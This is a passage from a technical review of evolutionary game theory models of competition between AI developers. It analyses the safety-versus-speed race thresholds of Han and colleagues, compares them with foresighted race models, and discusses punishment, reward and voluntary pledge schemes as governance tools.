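CS has a large share because the population is slow to leave it. The population cycles from AU to CS, then by neutral drift to AS, and then back to AU because nobody is left to retaliate. *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection* (Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak, 2005) found this cycle in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where always-defect, tit-for-tat and always-cooperate correspond to AU, CS and AS. The long-run average population can consist entirely of tit-for-tat players, even though always-defect is the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only strategy from which a lone deviator always loses. A small advantage can be enough to start the cycle. In a population of 100, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* gives a single tit-for-tat player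 a 1.3 per cent chance of replacing constant defectors, compared with 1 per cent for a mutant with no advantage.

The mutation rate cancels only if it is the same for every strategy. If unsafe developers try new practices half as often as the others do, the population leaves AU half as fast, and the share of AU rises from 20 to 33 per cent with no change in any payoff. Fudenberg and Imhof give a more extreme example with ten players and three strategies. The second strategy's share rises from 6 to 87 per cent when its users make mistakes one-hundredth as often as the others do.

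The results also depend on which mutations can occur. García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, dropped the assumption that a mutant is equally likely to use any strategy. In both of their test cases, reciprocity in the prisoner's dilemma and costly punishment in a public goods game, reasonable alternatives led to less cooperation. A governance model with equal mutation rates may therefore overestimate the success of a strategy such as CS, which requires a developer to monitor rivals and is less likely to arise by chance than carelessness.

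*Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games* (2015) shows that the method also works for several populations that learn separately. If developers, users and regulators each have two strategies, the chain has eight states, and each jump changes the strategy of one population.

### Which of two strategies replaces the other more easily

With only two strategies, the Fermi rule gives an exact answer. A lone B player takes over when the other Z − 1 players, all using A, fail to. The chance of this is 1 − φ(Z − 1), which is the last of the gaps from which the previous section built the fixation formula, so

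ρ_B = γ(1)γ(2)···γ(Z − 1) × ρ_A

Every γ is an exponential, so multiplying them means adding up A's payoff advantage for i = 1 to Z − 1. With i players using A, that advantage is

[a(i − 1) + b(Z − i) − ci − d(Z − i − 1)] / (Z − 1)

Over the whole range, the multipliers of a and d each add up to (Z − 1)(Z − 2)/2, and those of b and c each add up to Z(Z − 1)/2. The result is

ρ_A / ρ_B = exp(β/2 × [(Z − 2)(a − d) + Z(b − c)])

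A therefore fixes more easily than B if

(Z − 2)(a − d) + Z(b − c) > 0

The selection intensity affects the size of one strategy's advantage over the other, but never which strategy has it. For large Z, the difference between Z − 2 and Z is negligible, and the condition becomes a + b > c + d, which is risk dominance.

For the safety standard of the earlier sections (5 and 0 for safe developers, 3 and 1 for unsafe ones), the left-hand side is Z − 8. Safe practice is risk-dominant in a large population, but unsafe practice reaches fixation more easily among fewer than eight developers. With β = 1, the stationary distribution puts 18 per cent of its weight on safety with five developers, 50 per cent with eight and 99.75 per cent with 20. A model with 100 players would not show this reversal, which occurs in the range of developer numbers that matters for frontier AI.

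The one-third law instead compares a strategy's chance of taking over with what it would be by pure chance. A strategy can be more likely to take over than its rival but less likely than pure chance would make it. If the regulator fines unsafe developers 0.5 units in the five-developer version of this game, with β = 1, a lone safe developer has a 10 per cent chance of taking over and a lone unsafe one has a 6 per cent chance. Both are below the 20 per cent expected by pure chance. In a large population under weak selection, this pattern occurs whenever the threshold x* lies between one third and one half.

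Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008), in *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, proved that the same inequality determines which strategy is more common on average at any mutation rate. If the two sides of the inequality are equal, A's advantage when i players use A equals B's advantage when Z − i players use A. The process is then symmetric, so both strategies are equally common. Raising a or b from there makes A more common. The proof requires imitation to depend only on payoff differences, which is true of the standard Moran process only under weak selection.

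### How rare mutation has to be

For more than two strategies, the analysis depends on the small-mutation limit, which requires mutations to be rarer than its name suggests. When payoffs make no difference, Huang and colleagues' formula gives an average of about 1,035 steps until a mutant among 100 players has either taken over or died out. For the population to be uniform 95 per cent of the time, mutants must appear about 20,000 steps apart. On the previous section's yearly timescale, that is one random change of practice in the whole industry every 200 years. Among five developers, the same requirement allows one about every 80 years.

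Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2012), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, derived general bounds on the mutation rate for large populations. They measured error as the difference between the true stationary distribution and that of the small chain. In games without a stable mixture, the error stays small if the mutation rate per step is well below 1/(Z ln Z), which is about 0.002 for 100 players. In games with a stable mixture, the rate has to be below roughly exp(−Z)/√Z, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 players, and no industry could meet that condition. This stricter bound assumes a fixed selection intensity β. If β shrinks in proportion to 1/Z, the milder bound applies to all games.

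The small chain goes wrong in an example with 20 developers and β = 1, where each developer earns 1 against its own kind and 2 against the other kind. It has the industry entirely safe half of the time and entirely unsafe the other half. But if a developer switches at random just once in 1,000 steps, or every 50 years, the full process spends about 80 per cent of its time in mixed states, mostly near an even split. Both calculations give the same average number of safe developers, but an industry that is usually split between safe and unsafe developers poses a different problem for the public than one that alternates between entirely safe and entirely unsafe.

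In games with a stable mixture of strategies, the starting point hardly affects a strategy's chance of eventually taking over, because the population first moves to the mixture. Traulsen and colleagues simulated a game among 20 players in which the stable mixture was nine cooperators and eleven defectors. The cooperators' chance of taking over was about 15 per cent (for β = 0.05, with summed payoffs) whether they started as a quarter of the population or three quarters.

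### Frequent exploration

People try new things fairly often, and Antal and colleagues expect imitation among humans to come with high mutation rates. Even without selection, a population is mostly near one of the uniform states when the mutation rate is low and mostly near an even mix when it is high. *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations* puts the turning point at a mutation rate of 1/(2 + Z), about one mutation for every Z steps.

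With three strategies, exploration can also change which of them do well. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same three strategies that Imhof and colleagues studied, constant cooperators never make up more than a third of the population on average if exploration is rare, according to *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* (2008). If exploration is frequent, they can exceed a third, though in a ten-round game this requires the benefit of cooperation to be more than about 4.3 times its cost. Frequent exploration keeps some tit-for-tat players in the population, and they keep the number of defectors down.

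*Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games* (2009) has an example closer to regulation, a public goods game in which players contribute to a common pool that benefits everyone. If mutation is rare, cooperation and punishment of free riders emerge only when players can opt out of the game. With moderate mutation rates, high levels of cooperation are possible even when participation is compulsory. Relying on the small-mutation limit in a governance model could lead to the wrong conclusion that safe behavior emerges only if players can opt out.

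Assuming weak selection is also risky. Wu, García and colleagues (2013) proved in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games* that qualitative results derived under weak selection generally fail even at moderate intensities when a game has more than two strategies or more than two players. Most governance models meet at least one of these conditions, so their results need checking at several values of both β and the mutation rate.

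### Long-run averages and single races

A stationary distribution describes an average over a very long history. In the three-strategy example, AU has a share of 20 per cent, but this does not mean that an industry that is now entirely unsafe has an 80 per cent chance of being safe next year. Such an industry stays unsafe until an average of 67 mutants have appeared, because half of the mutants use CS and 3 per cent of those take over.

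The wait for safe practice to take over can be far longer. Among 20 developers with the safety standard and β = 1, the industry is safe 99.75 per cent of the time in the long run. Yet a lone safe developer in an unsafe industry has a 0.19 per cent chance of taking over, so it takes about 535 attempts on average before one succeeds. With one attempt every five years, the average wait is more than 2,600 years. Antal and colleagues warn of this problem for games with two stable states under strong selection, where both fixation probabilities are very small.

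The small-mutation limit involves an even longer timescale. *Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (2024) explains that its unit of time is the inverse of the mutation rate, so the average covers a longer history when mutation is rarer. The payoffs have to stay the same throughout that history. Traulsen and colleagues kept both the payoffs and β constant, as is usual in the field, and noted that either might change during evolution. In AI development, a new generation of models can change the payoffs within months.

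## The basic AI race model and its thresholds

Much of the later work builds on the payoff matrix from *To regulate or not*, published in its final form in 2020. Han and colleagues describe two developers racing to dominate an area of AI, and ask when copying one another leads developers to take more risk than is good for the group.

### How the race works

The race takes W rounds of development at speed 1. A developer that plays SAFE pays a cost c in each round and moves at speed 1. A developer that plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds. In each round, the two developers share market revenue b in proportion to their speeds. Whoever finishes first also wins a prize B, which is much larger than b, and developers who finish together split it.

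An unsafe developer runs two risks. In each round, it has a probability p_fo of being found out. Customers then avoid its product, so it earns nothing in that round, while a safe rival takes all of b. A developer that is always unsafe also has a probability p_r of suffering a disaster and losing everything it earned in the race. This risk is proportional to how often the developer skips precautions, so one that skips them half the time has half the risk.

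Leaving the prize and the disaster aside, a developer earns the following in one round:

| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | π_SS = b/2 − c | π_SU = (1 − p_fo) × b/(s + 1) + p_fo × b − c |
| UNSAFE | π_US = (1 − p_fo) × sb/(s + 1) | π_UU = (1 − p_fo²) × b/2 |

Developers choose among Always Safe (AS), Always Unsafe (AU) and Conditionally Safe (CS). Averaged over the rounds of a race, the strategies in the left-hand column earn:

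| | Against AS | Against AU | Against CS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS | B/(2W) + π_SS | π_SU | B/(2W) + π_SS |
| AU | (1 − p_r)(sB/W + π_US) | (1 − p_r)(sB/(2W) + π_UU) | (1 − p_r)[sB/W + (s/W)π_US + (1 − s/W)π_UU] |
| CS | B/(2W) + π_SS | (s/W)π_SU + (1 − s/W)π_UU | B/(2W) + π_SS |

A developer that wins the prize alone earns B/W per round if it takes W rounds, and sB/W per round if it takes W/s rounds.

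Han and colleagues mostly use b = 4, c = 1, s = 1.5 and B = 10,000. With 100 rounds, a detection probability of 0.5 and a disaster risk of 0.6, AS earns 51 against AS and 1.8 against AU, while AU earns 60.5 against AS and 30.6 against AU. Each developer does better by being unsafe, whatever the other does, although both would earn more if both were safe. Conditional safety doesn't help here, because a CS developer loses the prize to AU by playing safe in the first round and averages 1.5.

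### Short races

A race counts as short if the prize, spread over the rounds, is worth far more than a round's revenue (B/W much larger than b). Revenue and safety costs then hardly matter. Measured in units of B/(2W), the payoffs become

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU |
|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 1 | 0 |
| AU earns | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) |

Developers as a group do better if all are safe when 1 > s(1 − p_r), which means

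p_r > 1 − 1/s

Safe practice is risk-dominant when 1 + 0 > 2s(1 − p_r) + s(1 − p_r), which means

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the risk thresholds of 0.33 and 0.78 separate three zones. The innovation zone is below 0.33, where developers are unsafe and earn more than they would if all were safe. The compliance zone is above 0.78, where the risk is so high that copying spreads safe practice without any regulator. The dilemma zone is between them, where all developers would gain from safety but copying spreads unsafe practice. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation of short races is needed only in the dilemma zone, has no effect in the compliance zone and would be harmful in the innovation zone.

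The dilemma zone has a width of 2/(3s), so it narrows and moves towards higher risks as the speed advantage grows. It runs from 0.09 to 0.70 for s = 1.1, and from 0.67 to 0.89 for s = 3. With s = 1.5, copying leads to safety only when an unsafe developer's probability of losing everything exceeds about 0.78.

One modelling choice with a large effect on these numbers is to average payoffs per round. If all developers are unsafe, they finish s times as fast and so collect s times as much prize money per round, as if a new race began whenever the old one ended. That may suit a company that launches one product after another. If there is only one prize, it makes more sense to count the payoff of the whole race. Two safe developers then win B/2 each and two unsafe ones (1 − p_r)B/2, so both do better if both are safe at any risk above zero, and safety becomes risk-dominant at a risk of 0.67, whatever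 the speed. The innovation zone vanishes, unless the developers are so impatient that finishing sooner is worth the added risk.

The other choice is what happens to the prize after a disaster. In the payoff matrix, a safe developer never receives it from an unsafe rival, even if that rival has just lost everything. When an unsafe developer is found out, by contrast, its rival takes all of the revenue. If the rival also took the prize after a disaster, and disasters struck unsafe developers independently, then with s = 1.5 all-safe developers would earn more than all-unsafe ones at risks above 0.58, and safe practice would be risk-dominant above 0.59. The dilemma zone, which covered nearly half of the range of risks, would almost disappear. The result therefore depends on whether, for example, a carmaker whose self-driving system causes a fatal crash loses its market to a more careful competitor,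 or whether no market is left by then.

### Few developers in the population, many teams in a race

Han and colleagues use a population of 100 and state the condition for risk dominance in its large-population form. The exact formulas of the previous sections show what happens with fewer developers. When AS competes with AU for a large prize, the comparison of fixation probabilities, (Z − 2)(a − d) + Z(b − c) > 0, becomes

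p_r > 1 − (Z − 2)/(s(3Z − 2))

The next table gives this threshold for s = 1.5, along with two others. One is the risk above which a lone unsafe developer earns less than the safe developers. The other comes from the exact version of the one-third law, which assumes weak selection.

| Population size | Safe developers resist a lone unsafe one | Safe practice fixes more easily than unsafe | Weak selection favours a lone safe developer |
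|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| 2 | never | never | never |

In a very large population, the first and last thresholds are 1 − 1/(2s) and 1 − 1/(4s). With only two developers, safe practice is at a disadvantage at any risk below 100%, because a safe developer whose only rival is unsafe wins nothing, while the unsafe rival still has some chance of the prize.

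The first column also divides the dilemma zone into two parts. From 0.33 to 0.67, a developer among safe rivals gains by becoming unsafe, so universal safety would collapse without enforcement. From 0.67 to 0.78, a large population that is already safe tends to stay safe, but reaching that state is difficult.

The published settings are far from weak selection. With a disaster risk of 0.6 and 50 of the 100 developers safe, unsafe developers earn about 20 units more than safe ones. At β = 0.1, a safe developer that compares itself with an unsafe one therefore copies it 88 per cent of the time. Weak selection requires the product of population size, β and the payoff difference to be far below 1, but here it is about 200. Even at β = 0.001, the lowest value that Han and colleagues tried for short races, the product is about 2.

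The one-third law is therefore unreliable for these simulations. At a disaster risk of 0.9, it implies that a lone safe developer's chance of taking over is above the neutral 1 per cent, but the exact chance is about 0.09 per cent. The simulated population is still safe nearly all the time, because a lone unsafe developer is many orders of magnitude less likely to take over a safe population. But if the industry starts out unsafe, about a thousand developers would have to try safe practice, one after another, before it took over.

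Strong selection also makes the boundary at 0.78 very sharp. In the two-strategy version with 100 developers, raising the disaster risk by one percentage point changes the ratio of the two fixation probabilities by a factor of about 80,000. At a risk of 0.8, the long-run share of safe practice is practically 100 per cent with 100 developers, but 15 per cent with five developers and the same payoffs and β.

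Group size N, the number of teams in one race, has a separate effect. A safe team gets a share of the prize only if all N teams are safe. Han and colleagues show that the threshold for a short race then becomes

p_r > 1 − 1/(N × H_N × s), where H_N = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N

while the risk above which safety is better for the group stays at 1 − 1/s. For s = 1.5, the upper end of the dilemma zone rises from 0.78 with two teams to 0.88 with three, 0.94 with five and 0.98 with ten. The more teams there are, the likelier it is that at least one of them cuts corners and wins.

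These results assume that the teams in a race are a small random sample from a population of 100. For frontier AI, it may be more accurate to assume that all the developers who copy one another also compete in the same race, so that N = Z. If some developers are safe and others unsafe, the safe ones then win nothing, while each unsafe one has some chance of a share of the prize. Copying therefore favours unsafe development at every disaster risk below 1, however many developers there are, and the compliance zone disappears. The two-developer case in the table is the simplest example.

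### Long races and the case for promoting risk

If the race is so long that the prize is negligible in any one round (B/W much smaller than b), the revenue along the way decides the outcome. All-safe developers earn b/2 − c per round, and all-unsafe ones earn (1 − p_r)(1 − p_fo²)b/2. Safety is better for the group when

p_r > 1 − (b − 2c)/(b(1 − p_fo²))

This threshold does not depend on the speed s, because two equally fast developers share the revenue equally at any speed. CS is risk-dominant over AU above exactly half this threshold. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, safety is better for the group above 0.5, and CS prevails over AU above 0.25.

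At disaster risks between 0.25 and 0.5, the dilemma is therefore the reverse of the one in short races. At 0.3, for example, unsafe developers would average 1.4 per round, but copying leads them to safe practice, which earns them 1. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should sometimes promote risk-taking in long races, and suggest relaxing the monitoring, which would raise developers' average payoff in this range. Strict monitoring also removes the dilemma, but it does so by making unsafe development unprofitable, which leaves developers with the lower payoff. Where the disaster risk is high, an intermediate level of monitoring gives the highest average payoff.

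They also considered a heavier penalty, in which a developer that is found out loses its revenue for many later rounds as well. This changed nothing in short races, because the penalty does not affect who wins the prize. In long races, it had the same effect as certain detection.

Part of the case for promoting risk depends on how the model assigns risk to CS. Against AU, a CS developer is unsafe in every round except the first. The paper makes risk proportional to unsafe actions, so CS should face nearly the whole disaster risk, but the payoff matrix gives it none. If CS does bear the risk, it becomes risk-dominant over AU only at the point where safety is also better for the group. The competition between these two strategies then provides no basis for the over-cautious zone between 0.25 and 0.5.

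A more limited version of the argument holds if it is based on AS instead. With the same values and s = 1.5, once the detection probability is above about 0.18, AS is risk-dominant over AU at some disaster risks where the group would earn more by being unsafe. At a detection probability of 0.5, AS is risk-dominant at any disaster risk, although safety is better for the group only when that risk is above 0.33.

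Larger groups also widen the dilemma zone in long races. Every safe team pays the full cost c but gets only 1/N of the revenue, so safety takes a larger share of the group's revenue as N grows. With b = 6, c = 1 and no detection, the risk above which safety benefits the group rises from 0.33 with two teams to 0.83 with five. The risk above which CS prevails stays at c/b, or 0.17, but this again assumes that CS developers escape disaster.

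It is also unclear whether any real AI race would count as long. Han and colleagues do not specify how much time a round takes, and "short" and "long" refer to the size of the prize relative to revenue. With their published values, the prize per round equals the revenue per round in a race of 2,500 rounds. They place the long regime beyond 10,000 rounds, which is more than 800 years if a round is a month. A smaller prize would lower that boundary, but developers who expect an enormous reward for arriving first are in a short race even if it lasts for decades.

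Han's *Evolutionary game theory* (2023), a later summary of this and other work, is worded more cautiously. It says that in long races companies will take risks only when the danger is low, and that such risk-taking "should be regulated for society's benefit". Han still warns that premature rules could stifle innovation. He also concedes that applying the model requires estimates of the risk and of the gain from taking it, and that the data for them are usually missing early in a technology's development. Without those estimates, a regulator can't tell which zone a race is in.

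### Harm to people outside the race

"Social welfare" in this model means the developers' average payoff. The model leaves out users, bystanders and the rest of society, so a zone where unsafe development is best for "society" is one where it is best for developers. This omission is the most serious objection to the paper's policy conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties, and that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is a system that people use to make intimate images of others without their consent, which harms the victims at no expense to the developer.

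Han and colleagues partly answer this objection with an extension in which a disaster caused by an unsafe developer also destroys a fraction γ of its safe rival's payoff. The original model has γ = 0, and at γ = 1 the rival loses everything too. In short races, the thresholds do not change. But a safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize in these races and has almost nothing left to lose, so the result is weak evidence of how shared risk would affect developers with more at stake.

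In long races, sharing the risk makes unsafe practice more common because it now hurts the competitor too, which is an example of spite. With b = 4, c = 1 and no detection, the disaster risk above which CS prevails over AU rises from 0.25 to 0.33 for γ = 0.5 and to 0.5 for γ = 1. Han and colleagues describe this as an improvement in social welfare, because more developers take risks that are beneficial on average. That conclusion is odd, since the extension makes accidents more harmful, but it follows directly from how they measure welfare.

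The extension also doesn't let two unsafe developers harm each other; each faces only its own risk, p_r. If either one's disaster ruined both, both would have to avoid disaster, which has a probability of (1 − p_r)². For s = 1.5 in a short race, safety would then be better for the developers above a risk of 0.18 instead of 0.33, and risk-dominant above 0.71. With five teams, the first threshold drops to 0.08, so a risk that looks acceptable for one developer can leave the group worse off when everyone takes it.

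Outsiders are easy to add to the short race. Suppose that each disaster costs them h times as much as it costs the developer. Safety is then better for society as a whole when

p_r > (1 − 1/s)/(1 + h)

For s = 1.5, this threshold is 0.33 if outsiders lose nothing, 0.17 if they lose as much as the developer, and 0.03 if they lose nine times as much. Successful AI would presumably benefit outsiders too, and counting those benefits raises the threshold, but never back to 0.33. The upper boundary of the dilemma zone stays at 0.78, because developers who do not bear the harm have no reason to respond to it. Most of what the paper calls the innovation zone would therefore become part of the dilemma zone for any technology whose accidents mainly hurt outsiders.

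### Players who look ahead

The thresholds for risk dominance and fixation describe players who copy. If developers in the same short race instead work out their best move, being unsafe is their best choice whatever the rival does when the disaster risk is below 0.67 (for s = 1.5). Above 0.67, a developer should do what it expects its rival to do, so the outcome depends on trust. The boundary at 0.78 is the risk above which such a developer should choose safety if it thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

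Economists and philosophers have built race models on this kind of reasoning. In the earliest, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), n teams each choose a safety level between 0 and 1. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams, and 0 after a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that this makes a disaster equally bad for all firms, whereas in the basic version of Han and colleagues' model only the unsafe developer suffers.

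If nobody knows anyone's capability, a team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe rival is worth e times the safety level. Lowering safety also adds a risk of ε in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/n. The two effects balance at a safety level of μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore decreases with the number of teams n and their enmity e, and increases with the importance of skill μ.

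Armstrong and colleagues repeated the analysis for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. Reducing enmity (e) helps a great deal. With five teams that know nothing, halving e lowers the probability of disaster from 60 to 20 per cent. Adding teams nearly always increases the danger, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams gamble, and with many teams the winner is rarely weak.

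In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of cognitive tasks. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms devote a larger share to speed, and the risk that AGI ends in catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an account of the paper by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part in the race, so it may as well try to win.

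Extra resources always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. With few firms, extra resources make AGI safer because each firm can work quickly and still take precautions, but with many firms they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

The two approaches differ most clearly in what they predict when a firm slows down on its own. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, if a firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its rivals respond by slowing down too, and all can end up better off. In the imitation model, a lone AS developer gets no such response, because its unsafe rivals see only that it is losing.

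Armstrong and colleagues treat the race as a single simultaneous choice, whereas *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models how it unfolds over time. (Fudenberg also co-wrote the 2004 papers on finite populations.) Two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. While either continues, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Each firm weighs this risk against the proportional gain in profit from advancing further while its rival stands still. If another year of progress would raise a firm's profits by 5 per cent, the gain and the risk balance when the risk of disaster reaches about 5 per cent a year.

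If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond this point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too, because the rival has nothing more to gain. But the firms go at least as far as a monopolist would.

This reasoning can fail if firms take long enough to find out that a rival has stopped, because there are then equilibria in which both race until disaster strikes. If each firm thinks it sufficiently likely that the other is a type that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Armstrong and colleagues find that information about who is ahead encourages gambling, while Fudenberg and Koh find that prompt information about who has stopped can make restraint possible,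 so their differing conclusions about transparency concern different kinds of information.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that when foresighted players share the damage from a catastrophe and the winner gains a sizeable advantage, they deploy as early as they would without the risk, however large the damage. In the short race of Han and colleagues, by contrast, safe behaviour spreads once the personal risk is high enough. Whether a disaster mainly harms the player who causes it or harms everyone therefore matters even more for players who look ahead than for those who copy others.

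Foresight can also make firms too cautious. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms may deploy AI too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or hold back too long in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. This gives some independent support to the idea that a regulator might sometimes want to encourage deployment, although the reason is unrelated to Han and colleagues' long-race zone.

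The imitation model's central claim, that competition can push developers to take more risk than they would choose together, therefore does not depend on imitation. Neither does the claim that more teams usually make a race more dangerous. The boundary between all-safe and all-unsafe payoffs at 1 − 1/s also involves no copying, though it does depend on counting payoffs per round. The finding that safety is harder to establish in a small population does depend on imitation. For players who maximise their own payoff, a race between two is usually safer than a race among five. A merger of two frontier developers would thus reduce the danger according to Armstrong and colleagues. In the imitation model, it would have two opposing effects, because having fewer teams usually makes the race safer but a smaller population makes safety harder to establish.

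## Models of fines, rewards and voluntary pledges

In a short race, copying leads developers to skip precautions throughout the dilemma zone. If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones (s = 1.5), the zone covers disaster risks (p_r) from 0.33 to 0.78. Modellers have tried to prevent unsafe development by letting developers police or help one another, by letting them sign voluntary pledges, and by having an institution reward safe practice and fine unsafe practice.

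### Punishing an unsafe rival

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a punishing strategy, PS, to Always Safe (AS) and Always Unsafe (AU). A PS developer always takes precautions and punishes a rival that skips them. It might report the rival to the authorities or the media, or refuse to collaborate with it. From the next round on, the AU rival's speed drops from s to s − s_β, and the PS developer's speed drops from 1 to 1 − s_α.

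Suppose that the two reductions are equal and at least as large as s. Neither developer then makes any progress after the first round, and nobody wins the prize. The punisher still pays its safety cost c in every round, but this is negligible next to a large prize. Measured in units of B/(2W), which is what each of two safe developers earns per round from the prize, the payoffs are

| | Rival is PS | Rival is AU |
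|---|---|---|
| PS earns | 1 | 0 |
| AU earns | 0 | s(1 − p_r) |

Since mixed pairs earn nothing, PS is risk-dominant if two punishers earn more than two unsafe developers do, which means

p_r > 1 − 1/s

This is also the condition under which developers as a group do better if all are safe, so punishment now covers the whole dilemma zone. The zeros remove the disadvantage that safe practice has in small populations. Comparing fixation probabilities exactly gives the same threshold for any population larger than two.

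Punishers have difficulty spreading through an unsafe industry. A lone punisher halts every race it enters and earns nothing, while unsafe developers still profit from racing one another. At a disaster risk of 0.6, punishers in a large population earn more than unsafe developers only when they make up more than 37.5 per cent of it. Under strong selection, a lone punisher has almost no chance of taking over.

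With a weaker punishment (s_α = s_β, but below s), the unsafe developer still finishes first. It needs about W/(s − s_α) rounds instead of W/s, which lowers its average payoff per round. PS is then risk-dominant if

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α)

For s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 0.78 without punishment to 0.71 for a reduction of 0.5 and to 0.60 for a reduction of 1. This gradual improvement depends on counting payoffs per round. If there is only one prize and developers care about the whole race, an unsafe developer gains just as much by winning later, so a punishment that delays it achieves nothing and only stopping the race would help.

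Han and colleagues point out that punishment in ordinary cooperation games works only if the punisher loses much less than the target. In a race, it can work even when both lose equally, because the unsafe developer has a large prize to lose and the punisher was not going to win it anyway.

As with conditional safety, safe developers that never punish (AS) can replace punishers (PS) by neutral drift, and unsafe developers (AU) can then replace AS.

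### Over-regulation

Punishment becomes much more effective if it slows the punisher only slightly. With s = 1.5, s_α = 0.3 and s_β = 1, the punisher moves at 0.7 and its target at 0.5, so the punisher wins the whole prize. It averages about 1.4 units against an unsafe rival, while two unsafe developers facing each other earn 1.5(1 − p_r) each. Even a lone punisher therefore earns more than the unsafe developers around it when the disaster risk p_r is above about 0.07.

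When the risk is between 0.07 and 0.33, however, universal risk-taking is the better outcome in the model. At a risk of 0.1, an unsafe industry would average 1.35 units and a safe one 1. Yet with 100 developers, β = 1 and the usual prize and revenue, the small-mutation method predicts that everyone will use PS about 98 per cent of the time. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation, although it comes from developers suppressing one another's profitable risk-taking rather than from a regulator.

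The calculation counts only developers' payoffs, so whether this is a failure depends on who bears the damage. If outsiders lose nine times as much as the developer in each disaster, the punishers are suppressing risks that were not worth taking. If outsiders lose only as much as the developer, some over-regulation remains.

Another limitation is that only safe developers can punish, and they punish only unsafe ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that a company might slow a competitor, for instance with a cyberattack, for worse reasons. Such spiteful behaviour does best in small populations, so a model of a few frontier developers would need to allow for it.

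### Rewarding a safe rival

A developer using the rewarding strategy, RS, always acts safely and speeds up a safe rival by s_β, but slows itself by s_α in doing so. It might share knowledge or lend staff. In their 2026 review of social physics, Han and colleagues mention shared safety benchmarks and joint red-teaming, in which laboratories look for flaws in AI systems together. These would count as rewards in the model if they saved the other developer time.

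For a large prize, and if the reward adds enough speed for two RS developers to keep moving, the payoffs are

| | Rival is AS | Rival is AU | Rival is RS |
|---|---|---|---|
| AS earns | 1 | 0 | 2(1 + s_β) |
| AU earns | 2s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r) | 2s(1 − p_r) |
| RS earns | 0 | 0 | 1 + s_β − s_α |

RS is risk-dominant over AU if

p_r > 1 − (1 + s_β − s_α)/(3s)

Without rewards the threshold is 1 − 1/(3s), so a reward helps only if it adds more speed than it takes away. With s = 1.5, s_α = 1.5 and s_β = 3, the reward lowers the threshold from 0.78 to 0.44.

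But after moving from AU to RS, the population quickly moves on to AS, because an AS developer accepts rewarders' help, gives none in return and wins every race against them. At disaster risks below 0.67, a lone AU developer among AS developers has an advantage, and the cycle starts again. Punishers can defend themselves against AU, but the AS developers who replace rewarders cannot. Han and colleagues accordingly find that punishment reduces unsafe practice at least as well as reward in most of the dilemma zone. The exception is a reward that slows the rewarder substantially but speeds up the recipient far more. With the values above and a disaster risk of 0.75, rewards leave less unsafe practice than punishment does.

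Free-riding also explains why rewards do not cause over-regulation. In the innovation zone, where the disaster risk is below 0.33, AS replaces RS and AU replaces AS, so the industry returns to the risk-taking favoured in the model. However, this leaves every developer worse off than if they had sustained the rewards. With the same values, an industry of only rewarders would earn 2.5 units per developer, while an unsafe industry earns at most 1.5.

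If both strategies are available, PS exploits rewarders just as AS does, and the outcome is much the same as with punishment alone. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while a technology's risk is unknown, and that sanctions are better if regulators can establish early that the risk is high. Their examples of high-risk technologies are new aircraft models and medical products.

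### Pledges that developers may refuse

Someone who punishes only in the dilemma zone has to know the disaster risk and the speed advantage. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, look for a rule that works without this knowledge. Before a race, each of two developers can offer to commit to safety. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only those who break a pledge face punishment. There are five strategies:

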